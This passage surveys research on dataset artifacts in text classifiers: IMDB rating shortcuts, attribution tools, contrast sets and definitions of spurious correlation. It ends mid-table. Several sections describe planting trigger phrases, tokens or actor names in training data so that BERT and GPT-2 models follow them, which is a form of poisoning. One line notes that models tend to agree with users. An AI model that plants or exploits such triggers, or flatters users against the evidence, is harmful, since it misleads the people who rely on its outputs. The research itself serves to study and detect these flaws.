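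If the other words in a positive review with a high rating contribute c = 2, the log-odds are 6.4, and the classifier gives a probability of over 99% that the review is positive. Removing the rating lowers the log-odds to 2, which still means a probability of 88%. Changing it to a low rating lowers them to −1.4, so the probability drops to 20% and the prediction flips. If the text is more emphatic and contributes c = 5, the log-odds with a low rating are 1.6, and the prediction stays positive.

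On this model, deleting a rating flips a prediction only if the rest of the review points the other way. Such reviews are rare because reviewers mostly give scores that fit their text. Inverting the rating also flips the prediction when the text supports the original label, if the new rating is stronger evidence against that label than the text is for it. So a classifier could give ratings all the weight that the training data justify and still keep its prediction for many reviews. The 62 unflipped predictions show that BERT used more than the score, but they don't show that the score counted for little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also note that the edits lowered the probability of the originally predicted label, which a count of flips doesn't measure.

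The sum is a simplification, because people who give a film 10/10 presumably praise it more than people who give it 7/10. But an earlier experiment measured the rating's contribution directly by leaving out the review. In *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation*, Shleifer (2019) typed strings such as "Rating 6/10" into an IMDB classifier built on ULMFit, a language model pretrained on Wikipedia. The predicted probability of a positive label was 0% for every whole number from 0 to 6, 38% for 6.5, and 100% from 7 upwards.

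The jump comes just below 7, the lowest score that counts as positive in the dataset. The classifier treated 6/10 as completely negative, although many people would call that score mildly favourable and no labelled review had it. If BERT behaved similarly, subtracting a rating from ten would sometimes have been a weak edit, because it turns a 4 into a 6 and BERT would have treated both as negative.

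Shleifer also found that the classifier was no more accurate on the reviews that end with a rating (about 0.7% of the total) than on the others. That fits the figure for deleted ratings. When the rating and the text agree, a good classifier can usually label the review correctly without the rating, so its dependence on the rating shows only when someone makes the two disagree.

### Would other tools have found the ratings?

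Pezeshkpour and colleagues knew about the ratings before they started, and used them to test whether attribution methods would have led a developer to the artifact.

Feature attribution scores the words of the text that the classifier is judging. One version uses gradients, as MiCE does when it chooses which words to blank out. A gradient can be close to zero when the classifier is already certain, because a small change to any one word no longer matters. Integrated gradients, a refinement, start from an uninformative baseline and move towards the real text in *m* small steps. If x_i is the vector for word i, b_i is its baseline and f is the classifier's output, the score of the word is

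(x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_i f(b + (k/m)(x − b)),

where k runs from 1 to *m*. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the distance travelled.

Instance attribution scores training examples instead of words. One method estimates a training review's influence, which is how much a prediction would change if that review had counted for more in training. Another method, which takes less computation, finds training reviews whose internal representations in the classifier are similar to that of the review being classified. Both methods return whole reviews, and the user has to work out what they have in common.

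Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two approaches. For each test review, their program takes the 10% of training reviews with the highest scores and the 10% with the lowest. It uses gradients to find the most important word in each, and then lists the words that come up most often. A variant trains a small word-based classifier to tell the most influential reviews from the least influential, and lists the words with the largest weights. The test was whether a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words:

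| Tool | Number among the top five words |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% |
| Word–label statistics: mutual information | 20% |
| Word–label statistics: competency test | 0% |
| Gradients | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influence alone | 0% |
| Influence with gradients | 98% |
| Influence with integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influence with word-based classifier | 48% |
| Similarity with gradients | 84% |
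| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similarity with word-based classifier | 99% |

The best combinations found a number for almost every review, but others did worse than plain gradients. For the word-based classifier, the rate was 99% with similarity scores but only 48% with influence scores. A developer who doesn't know what the artifact is has no obvious way to choose the right combination.

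The word–label statistics are computed only from the training data, so they produce one list of words for the whole dataset instead of one per review. Their 20% means that one of the five words on that list was a number. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable with those for the combined methods, which had the advantage of starting from reviews chosen because they contain ratings. The competency test, which identifies words that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, scored 0%, but ratings were among its top ten words.

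The figures for gradients may also be too low. A gradient has one number for each position in a word's vector, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged these numbers, so positive and negative ones cancel out. MiCE adds up their sizes instead. Bastings and colleagues compared such methods on BERT classifiers with planted shortcuts in three datasets. Between 87% and 100% of the top-ranked words belonged to the shortcut when they used sizes, compared with 34% to 46% when they used averages.

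Statistics about single words are especially poor at detecting ratings. Bastings and colleagues point out that "3" alone is no sign of a negative review, while "3 out of 10" is. Friedman and colleagues therefore searched the training data for longer patterns. Without using the labels, their program learns a grammar, a set of rules with probabilities for building sentences from smaller pieces. It then breaks every sentence into pieces and ranks the pieces by how much they reveal about the label. One rule produced many kinds of ratings, including "my grade : f", "my vote is eight" and half a star out of four.

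A search of the data alone can therefore find the ratings if it looks beyond single words. It also found forms of rating that a test limited to scores out of ten would miss. But the same list includes patterns that a classifier may not rely on. Negative reviews mention the film's length almost three times as often as positive ones, and names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll occur mainly in negative reviews. To find out whether a classifier relies on an actor's name, someone has to change the name and see whether the prediction changes.

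Pezeshkpour and colleagues make this kind of check the last step of their procedure, and they had people carry it out in a small user study. They planted artifacts in IMDB training reviews, for example by inserting neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" or "mysterious" into positive reviews only. Nine graduate students then tried to name the planted words by looking at reviews the resulting classifier got wrong, with help from one of the attribution methods. They could also type in their own texts and see the predictions. They identified 47% of the artifacts with the combined method, 32% with integrated gradients and 4% with influential reviews alone. They also queried the classifier most with the combined method, about 29 times per task, compared with 6 for influential reviews. The percentages are rough because the study had only nine participants.

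### A phrase planted in a reading test

It's hard to grade a tool on a natural artifact, because nobody knows exactly what the classifier has learned. So Ross and colleagues also used a technique called data staining, in which they tried MiCE on a model they had deliberately spoiled. They used RACE, the set of multiple-choice reading questions on which MiCE had performed worst.

They first searched the 87,866 training questions for passages with a sentence that shared at least four consecutive words with the correct answer. They dropped cases where that sentence had more in common with a wrong answer, leaving 11,188. They then put "It is interesting to note that" before the matching sentence in enough of these passages to make up 10% of the training data. A model trained on this data could learn to pick whichever answer is closest to the phrase.

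The spoiled model answered 84% of the test questions correctly, the same as a model trained on the original data. The test passages had not been altered, so the new rule made no difference there. The IMDB test reviews do contain ratings, so the shortcut gives the right answer and accuracy again hides the problem.

MiCE's edits did reveal a difference. One passage describes a strict father whose four children all went to the same university, and the question asks how many of them went there. The model correctly answered "All". To change the answer to "Three", MiCE inserted the planted phrase, followed by a statement that "three of them got good marks" at the university. The model then answered "Three", even though the passage still said that all of them went.

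The phrase appeared in 17.2% of the edits that MiCE made for this model. Someone who reads 20 randomly chosen edits has about an 88% chance of seeing it at least twice, and such an odd repetition would stand out.

Highlighting the important words in the test passages could not have revealed the phrase, because the phrase was not in any of them. MiCE could insert the phrase and show how the model responds to it. Ross and colleagues present this as a key advantage of MiCE over highlighting methods. The combined method of Pezeshkpour and colleagues avoids the same limit by highlighting words in training examples, where the phrase does occur.

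Both approaches depend on the training data. MiCE's editor probably would not have produced the exact phrase without having seen it there. Some of the 17.2% may therefore reflect patterns the editor learned rather than ones the model relies on, as with the ratings that MiCE inserted into film reviews. Running the same editor against a model trained without the planted phrase would show how many insertions come from the editor alone, but Ross and colleagues report no such comparison.

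The passage about the father has a similar weakness. The inserted sentence contains the planted phrase, but also the word "three" and the name of the university, which might have been enough to mislead the model. A direct test, like the one with the ratings, would take many passages, put the phrase in front of a sentence that matches a wrong answer, and change nothing else. The share of answers that flipped would show how strong the planted shortcut was.

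### Later planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues included a direct test of this kind in their comparison of attribution methods. They added made-up tokens to copies of film reviews and other texts, and labeled each copy according to its tokens. In the simplest version, one token means positive and another means negative. In a harder version, which resembles a rating more closely, the label depends on the order of two tokens. The altered copies made each training set 20% larger.

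Bastings and colleagues then inserted the tokens into test texts. BERT classifiers trained on the altered data gave the label the tokens indicated at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half of the time, no better than guessing. On ordinary IMDB reviews, the classifiers trained on the altered data were on average only 0.2 percentage points less accurate, so testing on the usual data would again not have revealed the problem. Results were very similar on test sets in which the tokens always contradicted the review's original label.

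These planted tokens override the text almost every time, compared with 34% to 38% for the ratings. This is probably because the tokens set the label in the altered examples regardless of the text, so a classifier could fit those examples only by ignoring the text. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reassigns labels to make a model use the planted feature, since it might otherwise reach high accuracy without it. This makes for a clean test of a tool, but natural artifacts usually agree with the rest of the text and may be harder to detect. The phrase in RACE was closer to a natural artifact in this respect, because it always accompanied an answer that the passage supported.

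*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) addresses another problem, which arises when a test removes a planted cue. If every training example contains the cue, a text without it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's prediction may change for that reason alone. The experiment therefore planted a cue throughout an NLI dataset but masked it in 10% of the training examples, so that the model was trained on texts both with and without it.

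Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a much weaker and more realistic cue. They took two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews and arranged for one actor's name to appear only in positive training examples and another's only in negative ones. The names were arbitrary (Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler were one pair). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these excerpts, and then tested it on three versions of each test excerpt that differed only in the actor. With the names in just 0.3% of the training examples, the results were:

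| Gold label | Original actor | Actor planted in positive reviews | Actor planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% correct | 97% correct | 54% correct |
| Negative | 70% correct | 33% correct | 87% correct |

When the names were in 1% of the training examples, accuracy on negative excerpts with the "positive" actor fell to between 1% and 7%, depending on the actor. A mismatched name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points when each name was in 0.1% of the examples and one in five of those examples didn't have the label linked to that name.

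An artifact can therefore be rare and still have a large effect. The ratings that Friedman and colleagues found are more common, appearing in up to about 4% of the training reviews, and nearly as reliable. Yet changing them flipped only about a third of BERT's predictions, perhaps because a full review offers far more evidence against a false rating than two sentences do against a name. Ratings also come in many forms, so a classifier sees each form less often.

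Eshuijs and colleagues also looked at a negative excerpt that calls an actor talentless and ends with a rating the reviewer wrote, "4/10". Integrated gradients gave the rating hardly any importance. So did LIME, which repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple formula to the changes in the prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues' new method, which traces the model's internal steps back to individual words, ranked the "10" first. They count this as a success, but they didn't change the rating in that excerpt. The insult alone might have been enough for a negative prediction, in which case LIME and integrated gradients were right.

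Matton and colleagues use edits both to measure a shortcut and to cancel it. They fine-tuned six open language models to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct. Each solution came with a remark such as "I think this solution is correct", and the training data linked the remarks to the labels 95% of the time. For each test example, they changed only the remark and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The average shift measures the strength of the shortcut and, unlike a flip rate, includes changes too small to flip a prediction.

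Matton and colleagues then reversed the link in the test data. They scored the models by the probability that a model rates a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models scored 0.06, so they nearly always followed the remark. Averaging each model's predictions over all versions of the remark raised the score to 0.70. The planted link was not the only cause of the score of 0.06, because the same models already tended to agree with the user without any fine-tuning, scoring 0.11.

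In a second task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the planted shortcut was the person's gender. Averaging over versions of the biographies with the gender changed raised the score from 0.27 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. The method doesn't require access to the training data or the model's weights, but the user has to know the shortcut and its possible values.

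## When a flipped prediction is evidence of a dataset artifact

When researchers plant a phrase or a name in training data, they know that it has nothing to do with the task. Nobody planted the ratings in the IMDB reviews. The reviewers wrote them to tell readers what they thought of the film, so it takes some argument to get from "the prediction flipped when the rating changed" to "the classifier learned an artifact". The argument needs five premises:

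1. The edit changed only the rating.
2. The edited review is a text that the classifier could meet in use.
3. The same edit also flips predictions for other reviews.
4. Ratings correlate with the labels in the training data.
5. The correlation is not part of the task.

Experiments and counts can test the first four, and ratings satisfy them fairly well. The fifth depends on what people want the classifier to do, and most of the disagreement is about that.

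### What the edit changed

MiCE replaced one number in the war-film review and left the other 104 words alone, so only that edit can have caused the flip. But the edit also made the score contradict the review's praise, and a classifier might respond to that contradiction, for example by treating the praise as sarcasm. In Shleifer's experiment with bare ratings, a low score was enough for a negative prediction even when there was no praise to contradict. This suggests more simply that the classifier, at least the one in that test, responds to the score itself.

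Isolating a feature is much harder when you keep it fixed and change the text around it, because the new text has features of its own. NLI models, for example, tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a RoBERTa-large model on examples with this overlap but no entailment. It labelled 93.6% of them correctly when they came from MultiNLI, the dataset it had trained on, but only 56.2% when they came from a purpose-built test set. That test set uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the errors probably came from the grammar rather than the overlap.

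Ross and colleagues wanted their edits to be fluent, and each phrase in the edited film review is ordinary, but reviews rarely combine praise with a low rating. Going by the counts of Friedman and colleagues, only about a dozen of the 429 training reviews with a low rating were positive, and some of those may quote another person's score. The classifier therefore had little chance to learn how to label such reviews. Deleting the rating avoids this problem, since most reviews have none, but it flips far fewer predictions than reversing the rating does.

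### Whether the effect recurs

Ross and colleagues selected the war-film edit from thousands because it looked suspicious, so it doesn't show how often ratings determine a prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose their edits in advance and applied them to 100 reviews, so their flip rates of up to 38% don't have this selection bias.

Hiding a word can flip many predictions even when the classifier uses that word legitimately. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier to tell hateful and offensive tweets from harmless ones, and then hid single words. Hiding "the" flipped 12.7% of predictions and hiding "is" flipped 12.5%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Neither word has anything to do with hatred, so these flips seem to come from an artifact. Hiding "white" flipped 33.3%, but the classifier also gave a lot of weight to "trash", and a sound classifier might well change its prediction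 when half of the insult "white trash" is hidden.

### Testing the training data for a correlation

An edit can also repeatedly flip predictions when the training data contain no matching correlation. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the training examples with the most influence on a prediction often had the same form of question as the test example, such as "Is X the same as Y?" They reworded test questions of this form as "Is X and Y the same?", and 10% of predictions flipped, although none should have. When they changed the wording to "Is X different from Y?", all predictions should have flipped, but only 23% did. The model handles these questions badly, but questions of this form aren't correlated with a particular answer in the dataset, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that the pattern does not quite fit their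 definition of an artifact.

To check whether a word does go with a label, Gardner and colleagues propose a statistical test in *Competency Problems*. It builds on their model of biased collectors, who discard negative texts with a given word with probability *r*. Since they keep 1 − *r* negative texts for every positive one, the positive share is 1/(1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*), or 0.667 when *r* is 0.5. The test compares the share in the finished dataset, p̂, with the share p₀ that an unbiased collection would have:

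z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of texts that contain the word, and p₀ is 0.5 if there are two labels. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z shows how many times larger the observed deviation is. At the usual 1% level, z has to exceed 2.33. With a rejection rate of one half, the results depend heavily on *n*:

| Texts with the word | z if the share is exactly 0.667 | Chance that the test detects the bias |
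|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.167 / 0.10 = 1.67 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.167 / 0.05 = 3.33 | 86% |

The collectors are equally biased in both rows. A larger dataset from the same collectors will therefore have more words with a detectable skew, even though no word is more skewed than in the smaller dataset.

When thousands of words are tested, some will have a z above 2.33 by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing the 1% significance level by the number of different words, which is 28,000 for SNLI. For a dataset with two labels and that many words, z would have to exceed about 4.96. A word with a share of two thirds would need to appear in about 220 texts to count as biased, but a word that appears in 10,000 texts would need a share of only 52.5%.

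In SNLI, the test flagged many more words than earlier methods had. The words with the highest z-scores for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are very common but only slightly skewed toward that label. In a random sample of about a quarter of the data, the test flagged far fewer words, as the formula predicts.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether models pick up such slight correlations. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a trained model each word alone. On SNLI, the predicted probability of the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the amount of data explains the smaller difference, although they used a different model for RTE. They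 acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input, so the effect in a full sentence may be different.

Later researchers have used the test to compare datasets. *ToMATO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for how well language models infer what people think and feel, applied it to the answer options of four such benchmarks. The test flagged 1.16% of the words in the new benchmark and between 3.34% and 6.04% in the others. These percentages don't rank the benchmarks very reliably. At the threshold used, 1.96, about 5% of common words would be flagged by chance, and a larger benchmark will have more flagged words even if its writers were no more biased.

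For the IMDB ratings, the test leaves no doubt. These z-values follow from the counts that Friedman and colleagues give for patterns in the training reviews:

| Pattern | Reviews | Share with the more common label | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | 429 | 96.8% negative | 19.4 |
| High rating or "highly recommended" | 486 | 98.8% positive | 21.5 |
| Length, such as "90 minutes" | 1,412 | 76.7% negative | 20.1 |
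| Names such as Steven Seagal | 174 | 95.5% negative | 12.0 |
| Names such as James Stewart | 751 | 88.6% positive | 21.2 |

Because Friedman and colleagues searched for patterns that predict the label, the values are slightly inflated, but all are far above any reasonable threshold. Mentions of a film's length and of certain actors score about as high as the ratings. So the test can establish that a correlation exists, but not whether a classifier should use it.

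A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that the classifier learned it there. BERT and RoBERTa may have learned to associate 4/10 with disappointment during pretraining. A clean test would be to train the same model on reviews without ratings and see whether the flips persist. Shleifer's classifier provides some indirect evidence that the association came from the training data, because its predictions changed at IMDB's own cutoff. A model that had learned about ratings only from ordinary writing would probably not change its predictions at that exact point.

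### What makes a correlation spurious

Pezeshkpour and colleagues define an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training distribution, *D*, but not in an ideal distribution, *D*\*, which represents the task the developers want the model to learn. Nobody can sample from *D*\* directly, but the researchers suggest approximating it by imagining well-trained experts labelling a careful sample of the texts the model will be used on in practice.

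Whether ratings are an artifact depends on the choice of *D*\*. If *D*\* consists of IMDB reviews as people write them, ratings correlate with the label there too, so they are not an artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call them an artifact because they assume, in a footnote, that the task is to infer sentiment from free text, which presumably doesn't state the answer. That assumption is reasonable.

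Kaushik and colleagues define a spurious association by its cause instead of by reference to an ideal distribution. In their view, it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of the feature and the label, and not from an effect of one on the other. Gulls often appear in photographs with beaches, but "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". To apply this idea to a text, we can imagine changing the feature and consider whether the label would still fit. Changing a film's genre leaves the reviewer's opinion the same, but changing the rating seems less likely to. When Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews, some workers changed the ratings along with the wording.

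However, editing the text of a review can't change the stars behind its IMDB label. Strictly speaking, no word in a review causes its label, not even "amazing", because the reviewer's opinion causes both. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the direction of causation is often debatable in language tasks, and that if the label comes first, we can reverse the test and ask whether a different label would have changed the feature. A reviewer who gave the war film four stars would not have written "7/10", but the film would still have had the same actors. In either direction, the causal definition groups ratings with words of praise and blame.

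Gardner and colleagues take a much stricter view, arguing that in language understanding *all* correlations between a single simple feature and the label are spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature is informative about the label, so that with two labels p(*y* | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i. Their reason is that meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review or after a negation, so a competent reader would never decide on that word alone. The same holds for ratings, since "How did this get 9/10?" is not praise.

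They accept that treating "amazing" as a sign of a positive review is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, but the word is misleading when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how people express opinions. Ratings are artifacts by this standard, but no more so than "amazing", and hardly anyone would report a classifier's response to "amazing" as a fault.

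### Objections to the strict view

Eisenstein agrees that every correlation of this kind deserves suspicion but argues that some deserve much more than others. In a toy example, reviewers write about pizza and sushi, and they tend to prefer pizza. The probability of a positive sentence about pizza is (1 + α)/4, and so is that of a negative sentence about sushi. The other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. Among sentences about pizza, the positive share is then

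P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2,

or 75% if α is 0.5. The word "pizza" is informative, yet replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion in any sentence. A model that relies on it will fail wherever people prefer sushi.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose that reviewers use a negation in exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. "Delicious" then appears as often in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise, so neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the label on its own. But changing either word reverses the opinion, and a good model's prediction should flip. Real texts almost never have such an exact balance, so nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

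Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that following the strict view all the way would leave a model nothing to learn. They imagine a training set of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data satisfy the definition of a competency problem. A model can still memorize the pairs of words, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the dataset's builders would have to balance pairs of words too, and then longer combinations. Once they had balanced combinations as long as the longest text, no combination of words in the data would predict the label.

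Their other objection is that people need defaults. Someone who hears a question about "the president" without a date assumes it means the current one, and is usually right. A model that has never learned such defaults will do worse whenever it has little context. Ratings can also serve as a default. If a reader knows nothing else about a review, "7/10" is a good reason to think the author liked the film.

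### Necessary and sufficient features

To separate the cases, Joshi and colleagues define two probabilities for a feature X with the value x and a label y. Y(X = x) is the label a text would have if someone set the feature to x and left the rest of the text unchanged.

PN = P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

The probability of necessity (PN) measures how often the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding the feature to a text with another label would change its label to y. Both are averages over the texts in which the feature might appear. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS.

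The title "Titanic" in a film review has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of about zero, because replacing it with another title doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. If the prediction flips, the model is wrongly relying on the title. In an NLI hypothesis, the word "not" often has a high PN, because deleting it can turn a contradiction into something else, but a low PS, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict the premise. Even a perfect model has to use the word, so a flip after its removal is expected and isn't evidence of a shortcut. To expose a shortcut, a tester has to check whether the model also predicts contradiction for texts that contain "not" but have a different label.

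Reversing a rating is therefore more revealing than deleting it. If deleting the score flips the prediction, the score was necessary for that prediction, which may be reasonable when the prose is lukewarm. But when changing 7/10 to 4/10 flips the prediction for a glowing review, the new score was sufficient for a negative prediction despite the praise.

The formulas don't settle the status of ratings, however. If the label follows the score in the text, adding "4/10" to a positive review always makes it negative, so PS is 1 and the spuriousness is 0. If only the prose counts, adding the score never changes the label, and the spuriousness is 1. Someone still has to decide what the label means. The definitions lead to quite different results for three features of a film review:

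| What makes a feature spurious | Actor's name | "amazing" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the label in the data but not in the ideal distribution | depends on the ideal | no | depends on the ideal |
| It correlates because of confounding | yes | no | no |
| It is informative on its own | yes | yes | yes |
| It is not sufficient for the label | yes | partly | depends on the label |

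The actor's name is hard to classify under the definition by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. Films with James Stewart may get better reviews everywhere. If so, the correlation would also exist in the ideal distribution, and the definition would not count it as an artifact. But few people would want a classifier to call a review positive because of the cast.

### Are ratings fair evidence?

The case for letting a classifier use ratings is that they are good evidence, since a score states the author's verdict more clearly than anything else in the review. Human readers look for the score, and many would trust it over their own impression of a rambling text. Using it also matches the way the dataset's builders assigned the labels.

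The argument against using a score is that it makes the task too easy. Label leakage occurs when a model trains on information that it won't have when it makes real predictions. For example, a program that estimates yearly salaries would do very well in tests if its data included monthly salaries, but it would be useless for people whose pay is unknown. A score in a review is similar. It isn't strictly a leak if the classifier will only process IMDB reviews, because some reviewers will keep writing scores in the text. But a site that collects star ratings has little need for a program to guess them. Sentiment classifiers are more useful for forum posts or letters, where people rarely give a score out of ten.

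The leaked ratings seem to inflate accuracy very little. Ratings and similar phrases appear in about 4% of the training reviews. If they are equally common in the test reviews, and deleting them would turn 9% of the predictions for those reviews from right to wrong (the full flip rate for BERT), accuracy on the whole test set would fall by 0.09 × 4, or about 0.4 percentage points. The classifier has to rely on the prose in the other 96% of reviews, so its high accuracy shows that it can. But the usual test can't show how well it uses the prose when a review also contains a score.

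A developer could also accept ratings as evidence but object to the weight a classifier gives them. A heavy weight is correct in IMDB, because a low score there almost always comes with a negative label. The same weight would cause errors on a site whose users score more harshly. Almost anyone would fault a classifier that treats 6/10 as completely negative, as Shleifer's did, because it has learned a cutoff that the dataset's builders chose for convenience.

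Researchers often skip this discussion. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers explain what is wrong with spurious correlations and shortcuts. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on the statistical meaning of "spurious", that the correlation is not causal. The most common reason was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), potential harm (28%) and the fact that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

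These standards conflict in the case of ratings. People use them, and they are relevant to the reviewer's verdict, but a rule based on them doesn't generalize to texts without scores. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and mostly reflects what developers or users want. They add that no correlation holds in every possible dataset. Anyone who calls a correlation spurious because it doesn't generalize should specify where the model is meant to work, which researchers seldom do. The rating shortcut would be acceptable in a model meant for film reviews on IMDB, but spurious in one meant for opinions in ordinary prose.

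### The right label for a glowing review that ends in 4/10

The edited war-film review has no obvious gold label. Applied literally, IMDB's labeling rule still makes it positive, because the rule uses the stars that the reviewer selected, not numbers in the text. The original review was positive, so its reviewer must have selected at least seven stars, and MiCE did not change that. One could argue that the edited review is negative, because its text now mentions four stars, which IMDB counts as a negative rating.

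For the negative label to be correct, a reviewer must have selected four stars and still called the acting outstanding and the film fun. That is possible but unlikely, because people who dislike a film usually write a different review. A glowing text with a low score is more likely to contain a slip or use another scale. Under the additive model of Matton and colleagues, the prose would have to favour a positive label by about 30 to 1 to outweigh a low score, but that model does not account for slips. A researcher could get better evidence from the dataset by collecting real reviews in which the prose and the written score disagree, and counting how often the selected star rating agrees with each.

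It may be best not to label such a review. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that forcing a model to choose between fixed labels encourages it to use weak cues when a text is unclear. They tried the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" on a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on another set of film reviews. The sentence doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. They suggest letting models abstain or ask the user in such cases, although they admit that one example doesn't prove the problem is common.

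How the edited reviews are labeled can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used extreme ratings to flip 38 of 100 predictions. If the gold labels follow the prose, those flips are mistakes. If the labels follow the score, the flips are correct and the other 62 predictions are mistakes. If the edited reviews have no clear label, no prediction counts as a mistake.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which use label-preserving edits, from sensitivity tests, which use label-changing ones. An edit to a rating could serve as either, and for an invariance test the analyst has to decide in advance what is irrelevant to the label. Whichever label the analyst considers correct after the edit, the flips show that the score outweighed the prose in more than a third of the reviews. To determine whether a flip is right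 or wrong, an editor can rewrite the prose along with the score so that any reader would agree on the new label.

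## Expert edits as a stricter test

Before MiCE existed, a 2017 workshop held a contest called Build It Break It, in which some teams supplied sentiment classifiers and others tried to break them with small edits to film reviews. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) set out the rules in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. The "breakers" received 500 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, picked some, wrote an edited version of each, and supplied the gold labels. A pair of original and edited sentences broke a classifier if the classifier got exactly one of the two right. The edit also had to be specific enough to identify the cause of the failure.

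In *Breaking NLP*, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) report that a team from Ohio State University submitted 99 pairs, which broke a classifier 72.6% of the time on average. Sarcasm worked especially well. The team twice put quotation marks around words of praise, for example calling an actor "terrific" as the coach, and broke all six classifiers both times. When the team replaced a feather with a brick, making a film "as light as a brick", five of the six classifiers mislabelled it. The team also changed a "grim excuse for a romantic comedy" to a "grimly compelling horror film", so that the misery described in the rest of the sentence counted in the film's favour.

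Other pairs were less useful. The team added "not" to "This is one of the worst movies of the year" and judged that the sentence was still negative. No classifier broke, but a classifier that looks only for the word "worst" would also have labelled both versions correctly. None of the team's 12 pairs in which both sentences had the same label broke more than half of the classifiers.

Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended an outside check of the labels in future contests. In one edit, the team changed the description of a film from "a little too willing" to indulge its own weirdness to "just willing enough", and labelled the result positive. All six classifiers classified it as negative. A reader might well judge it negative too, since the sentence still describes the film as bizarre and sometimes repulsive.

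### Gaps in the data

In their 2020 paper on contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues turned such edits into a general method for testing models. They picture every possible input as a point on a plane, coloured by its correct label, with a winding border between the colours. If data collectors leave some regions empty, a straight line may separate the remaining points almost perfectly in both the training and test sets.

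SNLI has gaps like this. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in its contradictions but almost never in its entailments, even though it is easy to write a premise that entails "a cat is sleeping".

No dataset can cover a whole language, so Gardner and colleagues propose that experts cover the small area around individual test examples by making edits that change the label. Most of the text stays the same, including any artifacts in it, so a model that relies on those artifacts will probably repeat its old prediction and be wrong. In one negative IMDB review, the writer had high hopes for a film, was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. An expert changed these phrases to "extremely amused" and "quite happy", but kept the high hopes and a remark that the film had a bad review in the newspaper.

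Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's own authors to write the edits, because those authors know best which skills the dataset should test. They should first list those skills, then edit randomly chosen test examples to test them, without adding difficulties that the original test did not have.

They should do all this without looking at a model's predictions. An editor who sees which edits fool a classifier will tend to write more of that kind, and the finished set will mostly cover that classifier's weaknesses. A different model with other weaknesses would then look better than it is. The breakers in 2017 had seen some of the classifiers' predictions before they started, and MiCE uses the classifier at every step. Gardner and colleagues allow editors to use a model only on a handful of trial edits, to help decide which phenomena are worth the effort.

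### Contrast consistency

The formal version needs a distance d between inputs and a small limit ε. The local decision boundary around a test example x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the gold label of x′. Despite its name, it is a neighbourhood of labelled examples, not a line. A contrast set C(x) is a sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. Gardner and colleagues do not define a distance for texts. They leave it to the experts to judge which edits are small.

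A model f is consistent on a contrast set if f(x′) = y′ for every example in it. In their experiments, the model must also be right about the original. Contrast consistency is the share of sets for which this holds. Here are three invented pairs:

| Original | Gold label / prediction | Edited version | Gold label / prediction | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
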